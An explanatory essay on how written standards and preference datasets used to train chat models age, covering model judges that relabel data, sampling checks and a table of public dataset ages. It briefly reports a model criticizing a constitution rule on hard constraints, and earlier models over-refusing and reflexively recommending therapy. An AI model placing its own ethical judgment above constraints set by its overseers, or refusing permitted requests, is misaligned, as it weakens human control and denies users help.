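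Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* on January 22, 2026, and uses it in training. It replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI made a comparable change on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organized its guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency, and dropped much of its detailed advice on style.

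Developers can give a written standard to labelers, whose later comparisons will reflect it. They can also train the policy on the standard itself or on examples of the desired behavior, or have a language model judge answers by the standard and use its verdicts as preference labels.

The last route can update old data quickly. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons that favor detailed answers, and a new standard asks for answers no longer than the question needs. A model judge given this standard could relabel every pair. For the wine-stain question, the preferred answer might change from the six steps to the single sentence without a person looking at either answer again.

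The quality of such an update depends on how well the judge interprets the standard. The judge might correctly prefer shorter answers but also start rejecting a useful warning to test the cleaner first. People should check a sample of the changed labels before the developer trains on them. If they agree with 85% of 200 randomly chosen changes, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a serious misinterpretation. They should also check some unchanged labels, in case the judge missed any that should have changed.

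Publishing a new standard doesn't by itself change the old labels. If OpenAI still trains on comparisons that labelers made under its retired style guidance, its models could keep learning the old style. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has kept these comparisons or still trains on them. The date of the new Model Spec therefore shows when OpenAI's stated aims changed, but not when its preference data or models changed to match.

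Training on a standard also doesn't guarantee that a model will endorse every part of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was the first to criticize a rule in its constitution. The rule tells Claude to follow certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. Criticizing a rule is different from breaking it, but the example shows why developers have to test a model's behavior after revising such a document.

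A revised document is also weak evidence that the public's preferences have changed. It records what the company wants, which may have changed because of user research, new laws, an accident or a shift in staff opinion. Human comparisons have a similar limitation, since labelers follow the company's instructions, but they can at least reveal that people dislike the result.

### The age of public preference datasets

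Public datasets are easier to date than private ones because researchers describe them in papers, and the labels must be at least as old as the paper. The ages below are differences between publication years, so they can be off by several months.

| Project | Public preference dataset used | Year of the dataset's paper | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | OpenAI's summary comparisons | 2020 | 3 years |
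| Llama 2 (2023) | WebGPT comparisons | 2021 | 2 years |
| Llama 2 (2023) | HH-RLHF | 2022 | 1 year |
| CPPO (2024) | OpenAI's summary comparisons | 2020 | 4 years |
| Bhandari and colleagues (2026) | HH-RLHF | 2022 | 4 years |
| Bhandari and colleagues (2026) | UltraFeedback | 2023 | 3 years |
| Bhandari and colleagues (2026) | HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 2 years |
| Bhandari and colleagues (2026) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 2025 | 1 year |

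HH-RLHF, which contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, is still common in research. The 2026 experiments on BALIGN, which selects low-risk preference pairs, used it, and the 2026 study that introduced SAVE used UltraFeedback. Sharing datasets is reasonable because it saves money and lets researchers compare their methods. Old labels can work well for a study of forgetting as long as they are consistent, but they are a poor guide to what people want from a chat model now.

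The age of the answers may matter more than the age of the labels. Bhandari and colleagues used the "base" parts of HH-RLHF, from the first stage of Anthropic's project. Bai and colleagues generated those answers with the model they had before they trained any policy on human preferences. A reward model trained only on these pairs gets no examples of comparisons between two answers of the quality that current models produce.

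The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF was also a standard that Anthropic, its creator, wanted to replace as early as 2022. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and, at each turn, selected the more harmful of two answers. The other answer became the preferred one in training. This taught models what to avoid but gave them few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. At one stage, many of Anthropic's policy models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

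Bai and colleagues recommended that future projects have people choose the better answer instead. Researchers who still train on the original comparisons are therefore using a standard that its creators had already found inadequate. If helpfulness training weakens harmlessness as defined by these comparisons, part of the measured decline may be a drop in excessive refusals.

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps the same preferences and abilities when the developer collects new comparisons and releases a better version. A hospital or company that keeps the same model for three years will be using preference data at least three years old, even if the developer refreshes its own every week. Hosted models avoid this delay because the developer can update them directly.

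AI-generated labels are harder still to date because the answers, the judge model, and its instructions can come from different years. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged answers from models available in 2023. Having a 2026 model judge them again would update the labels but not the answers. The new judge may also rely on older training data, and its instructions may contain a standard written years before. For such a dataset, developers should report when the prompts and answers were written, which version of the judge labeled them, and what instructions it followed.

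Some training procedures keep no preference dataset. Instead, a model judge scores each answer as soon as the policy writes it. The scores are new, but the preferences they reflect date from the judge's training and instructions. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't specify whether any of them also judged answers, so their release dates can't be used to date Astra's preferences.
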